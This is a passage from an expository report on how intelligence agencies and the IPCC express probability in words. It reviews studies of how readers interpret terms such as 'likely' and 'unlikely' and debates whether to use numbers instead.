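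The officials' estimates still ranged from 30% or 40% up to 95%, and Obama found the discussion confusing, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. They argue that a range like this can always be condensed into a single, clearer estimate. They also think responsiveness was the only major kind of uncertainty that had changed since the fall, and that this change decided the matter. Their account relies heavily on the memoir of Michael Morell, then the CIA's deputy director, but the point about responsiveness holds even if other factors mattered too. Because the evidence was circumstantial both times, a confidence rating based on sources could have been "low" in the fall, when waiting made sense, and still "low" later, when it no longer did.

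The different meanings also explain a disagreement about whether analysts can be nearly certain and have low confidence. National Intelligence University researchers, in the paper that ODNI released, call it nonsensical to say with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. Yet in 2007 Michael Hayden, the CIA director, gave President Bush much the same combination. Analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was for military use, but Hayden could find no other parts of a weapons program and reported low confidence. Bush decided not to strike, saying his policy required an imminent threat.

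Hayden's statement makes sense if confidence means the quality of the direct evidence. A doctor can be nearly certain, without running any tests, that a patient does not have a rare disease. The statement makes much less sense if confidence means how far the estimate may move, because today's estimate should equal the average of the analyst's possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. An analyst whose estimate is 97% can therefore see at most a 6% chance of it falling to 50% or below. Even if the estimate rose to 100% in every other case, the average would be 0.94 × 100% + 0.06 × 50% = 97%. Chapter 19 of the report by SAS-114, a NATO research group on uncertainty in intelligence, criticizes confidence ratings for mixing several things in this way.

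In standard decision theory, someone who has to act now and cannot learn more should ignore confidence and treat a 70% chance the same whether the evidence is thin or excellent. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this but argue that evidence still matters ethically, because many people think governments should not harm anyone without concrete justification. Courts apply a similar principle when they exclude hearsay, even if it would convince a jury.

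They also tested whether people can use the distinctions. In 2016 they gave 223 national security professionals at the National War College three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each scenario included a numerical probability and short descriptions of the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and whether more investigation could change the estimate. The researchers varied these independently, and each of the three descriptions separately affected how the officials judged the decisions. In a second experiment, 1,000 online participants without special training could consistently tell the three apart when making political forecasts.

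The cases were brief and hypothetical, so they cannot show how much the distinctions would matter in a real crisis. The officials read plain descriptions, such as "little reliable evidence", rather than a single rating of high, moderate or low. The results therefore support explaining the reasons for uncertainty, as British analysts do in their statements, more than using the ratings.

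## How readers interpret the terms

A likelihood term works only if readers have roughly the right band in mind. To check this, researchers usually show people a sentence from a report, ask for their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability its author meant, and compare the answers with the official band. Many readers give estimates outside the band, even when they can look it up.

### US terms

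The CIA surveyed its own analysts and readers during the Cold War, before any of today's scales existed. Wark reports in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* that 240 intelligence analysts filled in a questionnaire, and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon filled in a shorter version. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a probability, in steps of ten points, or marked it as impossible to quantify. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one.

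Sixteen expressions passed the test. Analysts agreed most on "almost certainly", which 99% of them placed within ten percentage points of 90%. They most often took "likely" to mean 70% and "unlikely" to mean 20%. "Possibly" and "believe" failed, as did Kent's "serious possibility", which analysts took to mean anything from about 25% to 95%. The test was lenient, because two analysts could count as agreeing on "likely" even if one meant 60% and the other 80%.

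In Wark's study, policy officers gave lower numbers than analysts for five strong expressions. "Highly likely", for example, most often meant 90% to analysts and 80% to policy officers, which doubles the implied chance that the event won't happen. But for most of the other expressions that both groups rated, including "almost certainly" and "unlikely", the most common answers were the same. Wark's conclusion that policy officers "consistently" gave lower numbers is therefore too strong.

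In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the current US bands on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each read eight statements from US intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the words. Another could click on a link to the translation table, a third could hover over the term to see its band, and a fourth saw the band in brackets after the term.

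The researchers divided the overlap between each reader's range and the official band by the total span of the two. This lowers the scores of readers whose ranges are narrower than the band. Someone who thinks "likely" means 60–75% is entirely inside the US band of 55–80% but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin therefore re-analyzed the data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021), using the share of each reader's range that lay inside the band.

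| What readers saw | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, re-analysis | Best estimate inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Band on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Band in the text | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The scores rose, but the conclusion did not change, since numbers in the text still helped far more than the table. Only 47% of the people who had the link to the table clicked on it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight statements. Not opening the table explains only part of the problem, because the overlap on the original measure was still only 44% among people who opened it at least once.

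"Unlikely" was the worst of the four terms. Readers' best estimates averaged 29% when they read it in a report and 22% when they read it on its own, while the US band goes up to 45%. An analyst who writes "unlikely" for a 40% chance of a coup will probably lead readers to think the risk is much lower, as Kent feared.

### NATO terms

Mandel and Irwin also ran an experiment on NATO's scale, with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. They showed everyone NATO's terms, in most cases with the bands, and then a forecast that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or, in another version, die). In the forecast, some participants saw only the word, some the word with its band, and some only the band.

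Among people who had seen the full table, 40% of those given only the word made a best estimate inside the word's band, compared with 69% of those given the word with its band and 69% of those given the band alone. In the word-only group, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, although these people had just read the table.

That last result may be less alarming than it looks, because the forecast was about *half* the civilians and some people may have answered 50% for that reason. Numbers still had an advantage when the researchers left out everyone who had answered about 50%. All the participants spoke English as their first language, so the experiment can't show how well NATO's terms work for the many officers who don't.

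### IPCC terms

The psychologist David Budescu has led most of the research on how readers interpret the terms in climate reports. In the first experiment, described in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), participants put numbers on the terms in sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. Their answers differed significantly from the official bands, even when they could look the bands up.

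A 2012 study by the same team found that the average best estimate was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", according to Wintle and colleagues. The IPCC defines "unlikely" as at most 33% and "likely" as at least 66%. When people saw just the words, only 21% of their best estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges. A translation table did not improve this (19%), but including the numbers in the text raised it to 30%.

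The largest test followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. One group had the translation table, while the other saw a range next to each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)" (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). About 27% of the first group's estimates and 40% of the second's matched the IPCC's meaning. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numbers in the text also made readings more similar across languages, which matters because the IPCC reports to nearly every government.

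Even 40% is low for people who have the definitions in front of them. In Verma, Howgego and Padma's report on the study for the news site SciDev.Net, Budescu suggested that participants had let their own views of the events influence their answers. The bands also have strict cutoffs, so a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 85% is wrong by the IPCC's scale but right by the American one. And the experiments gave only one end of each range. Wintle and colleagues cite work by Harris and colleagues in which people read the terms as further from 50% when they saw "66–100%" instead of "> 66%". The 2010 note gives both ends, so its table may work a little better than these results suggest.

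IPCC authors also have trouble with the terms. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts contributing to the sixth assessment and its special reports. The experts gave a probability range for "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence. The table shows how many of their ranges fell inside the official band.

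| Term | With high confidence | With medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

The experts gave wider ranges, closer to 50%, when a finding was marked "medium confidence". Many evidently let the confidence level change the likelihood. Some of the survey's medium-confidence examples were sentences from real IPCC reports, even though the rule is to use likelihood terms only with high confidence or above. The survey asked which numbers best represented a finding, so some experts may have knowingly given their own interpretation instead of the official one. Still, if the people who write "likely (medium confidence)" interpret it in different ways, a minister is unlikely to interpret it correctly.

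### Negative words and grave events

"Unlikely" is hard to interpret partly because it is negative. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* describes a test in which people finish a sentence. They complete "There is a chance of flood, because" with reasons for a flood, such as heavy rain, but complete "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because" with reasons against one. Both sentences could describe a 20% risk. The IPCC suggests "the likelihood is low" as an alternative, but this also makes people think of reasons against, even without the "un-".

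Two phrases that convey the same probability can lead to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same probability. So even if a scale fixed the numbers perfectly, its wording could still influence readers' decisions. This is probably one reason why "unlikely" and "realistic possibility", the American and British terms for a 42% chance, leave such different impressions.

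Participants in Wintle and colleagues' own experiment also disagreed more about negative terms. The standard deviation of best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 13 for "likely" and "very likely".

How people interpret a term also depends on the subject. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, found that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One put it at 8 slopes in 100. This may be because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high for someone about to cross the slope. Intelligence analysts also write about rare and deadly events, and a reader who knows how rare coups are may also take "likely" to mean 50% or less.

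### Tables, brackets and new bands

The table below gives the share of best estimates inside the official band. The rows are not comparable because the bands, sentences and participants differed.

| Experiment | Words only | Translation table available | Numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| US terms, 2019 | 59% | 64% | 82% |
| NATO terms, 2021 | Not tested | 40% | 69% |
| IPCC terms, 2012 | 21% | 19% | 30% |
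| IPCC terms, 2014 | Not tested | 27% | 40% |

In the two experiments that had a words-only group, a translation table changed the result by five points at most. Numbers in the text added 11 to 29 points over the table. This effect is strong and consistent, but its significance is somewhat limited because people who see "likely (55–80%)" can simply copy the numbers. The experiments did not test whether they would also make better decisions.

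Whether the word or the number comes first may matter too. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research by Jenkins and colleagues in which people who read "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to pick outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, much as they did with "unlikely" alone. When the number came first, as in "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers spread fairly evenly around the correct one. The US, British and IPCC scales all start from the word, so putting the number first would be an easy change to try.

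Mandel and Irwin are also wary of brackets because readers may mistake the range for the analyst's own estimate. If an analyst writes that an attack is "likely (55–80%)", the range only defines the word. The analyst's estimate might be 75–85%, which straddles two bands. Budescu proposes letting IPCC authors narrow the range when they know more, for example to "likely (65–75%)". That would make the numbers more informative, but readers would have to work out whether a range was the standard one or the authors' own. Giving only the analyst's range would avoid the confusion.

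Another remedy is to keep the words and change the bands to fit what people already take them to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues did this in two studies in 2015, reported in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. The first used answers from about 340 Americans in Budescu's international survey, who had said what four IPCC terms meant to them in daily use. One method took people's best estimates and put the boundary between two terms where equal numbers of people chose each. The other also used their lowest and highest estimates to measure how well each probability fitted each term.

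| Term | IPCC band | From best estimates | From full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

The researchers then checked the new bands against the answers of British and Australian participants, who had access to the IPCC's bands but had never seen the new ones. Even so, the new bands from full ranges matched 50% of British and 45% of Australian best estimates, while the IPCC's matched 27% and 25%.

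But some of the gain comes from making the bands wider. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, a reader who assumes the midpoint of a 75–100% "very likely" band will be off by about 6 points on average, compared with 2.5 points for 90–100%. The new "likely" band is worse, because scientists could use the word for something with a 40% chance. It starts that low partly because the survey had no term for the middle of the scale. The IPCC could not sensibly adopt these bands as they stand, but they show how extreme its definition of "very likely" seems to the public.

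In the second study, Ho and colleagues derived probability bands from the responses of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested them on 27 British analysts. The bands based on full ratings matched 79% of the British judgments, compared with 53% for the US scale and 56% for an older British scale from Defence Intelligence. The bands based on best estimates matched only 58%, so the method matters a great deal. The samples are small, and ministers may interpret the terms differently from analysts.

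The UK government says its current bands match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues did not test the PHIA Yardstick, but the British analysts' average readings allow a rough check.

| Term in the study | Analysts' average | Band for the nearest Yardstick term |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 89% | ≈95% to <100% |
| Very likely | 83% | ≈80% to ≈90% |
| Likely | 74% | ≈55% to ≈75% |
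| Unlikely | 28% | ≈25% to ≈35% |
| Highly unlikely | 18% | ≈10% to ≈20% |
| Remote chance | 17% | >0% to ≈5% |

The analysts' interpretations of the four middle terms fit the Yardstick's bands, but the bands at both ends are too extreme. The analysts hardly distinguished "remote chance" from "highly unlikely", although the Yardstick gives them separate bands. They also disagreed widely about "remote chance", with a standard deviation of more than 30 points. The study did not cover "realistic possibility", the Yardstick's most unusual term.

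### Words or numbers

If numbers in the text work best, and NATO's terms add nothing once the numerical band is given, analysts could drop the words altogether. Mandel and Irwin favor this, but the British guidance rejects it because numbers would look too exact. Mandel, a Canadian defense researcher, considers it a misconception that putting a number on a probability makes it a scientific estimate. He and Irwin point out that an analyst can give a range as wide as the uncertainty requires.

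The evidence favors numbers for clarity, but Ho and colleagues note that people may still take a figure to mean "at least", "at most", "about" or "exactly" that much. The British worry about false precision is harder to assess, because the experiments on agreement did not measure whether a number made readers overrate the evidence behind it.

The closest thing to a practical test comes from Canada. Wintle and colleagues describe how Alan Barnes had his intelligence unit add numbers to its terms from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". His analysts first objected, as DIA analysts had in 1976, that percentages would look like scientific measurements. They got used to the numbers, and Barnes reported that people paid more attention to the judgments. He was promoting the idea, so his account calls for some caution, but eight years is long enough for serious problems to appear.

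The objection that people are bad at estimating probabilities is a weak argument for using words instead of numbers. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on words and numeric ranges, calls numbers precise and unambiguous but adds that intuitive estimates are often overconfident. An analyst who is too sure that an invasion will happen is just as overconfident when writing "very likely" as when writing "90%", and the number makes the mistake easier to find afterwards.

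Words also leave more room for persuasion than numbers do. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, ran two experiments, one with academics who reported research results to government policymakers. People with an incentive to push their audience in one direction used language strategically to do so. A fixed scale limits this but does not prevent it. An analyst who thinks a ceasefire has a 57% chance can correctly call it "likely" on the US scale, knowing that most readers will take the word to mean something nearer 75%.

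Numbers help a forecaster's credibility only in some cases, which may be one reason analysts resist them. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that when forecasters gave an event a low probability and it then happened, they kept more credibility if they had used a number instead of words. If the event did not happen, words were better for their credibility. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

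In their second experiment, words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. This should worry intelligence agencies more than false precision does, because their analysts are supposed to inform policy without advocating it. An official who reads that a rescue is "unlikely" to succeed may take this as advice to call it off, when the analyst meant only that the chance of success was about 35%.
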